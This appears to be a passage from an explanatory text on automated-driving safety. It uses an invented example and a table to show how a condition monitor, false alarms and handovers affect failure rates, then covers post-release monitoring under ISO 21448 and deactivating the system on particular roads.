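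An exclusion works only if the car detects the condition. In the invented example with 6 failures per million hours, suppose episodes of the condition last an hour on average. A monitor detects 90% of them immediately and misses the rest entirely. It also raises one false alarm per 100 hours. After each alarm, the car hands over to the driver or stops, and one in 10,000 of these manoeuvres goes dangerously wrong.

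| Failures per million hours | Condition fills 0.5% of driving time | Condition fills 1.5% of driving time |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| With monitor, if every handover or stop were safe | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| With monitor, including dangerous handovers and stops | 2.9 | 4.8 |

(These figures ignore the short time for which the system is off, and any crashes the driver has after taking over.)

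The monitor roughly halves the risk if the condition is present 0.5% of the time, and reduces it by 70% if the condition is present 1.5% of the time. It also makes the total risk less sensitive to an error in the estimate of how often the condition occurs. But in the last row, about half of the remaining failures come from the handovers and stops, many of which follow false alarms.

The calculation also assumes that the episodes the monitor misses are no worse than the others. If the monitor uses the same camera as the detector, it may fail in the same dense fog, and the benefit will be smaller than calculated. A condition can also make the response more dangerous. Werling and colleagues give the example of a slippery road, which can impair both the steering and the emergency stop meant to make a steering failure safe.

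### Checking the estimates in use

ISO 21448 also requires developers to plan how they will monitor the system after release. Counting failures is a slow way to find an error in the estimates. If a fleet drives 10,000 hours a day, failure rates of 6 and 16 per million hours mean about two and five failures in an average month, a difference that chance could easily explain. The fleet would spend about 1,500 and 4,500 hours a month in the condition, so the operator could notice the error much sooner by recording conditions as well as failures. However, one month may have unusual weather, and any errors in the cars' own measurements will affect the result.

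When the data differ from the model, the BMW framework allows the manufacturer to temporarily deactivate the system on particular stretches of road. This quickly reduces the risk there, but it stops the fleet from collecting evidence about how the system drives on those roads in fog. Before reactivating the system, the manufacturer needs new evidence from test drivers, or from cars that run the perception software in the background while a person drives.
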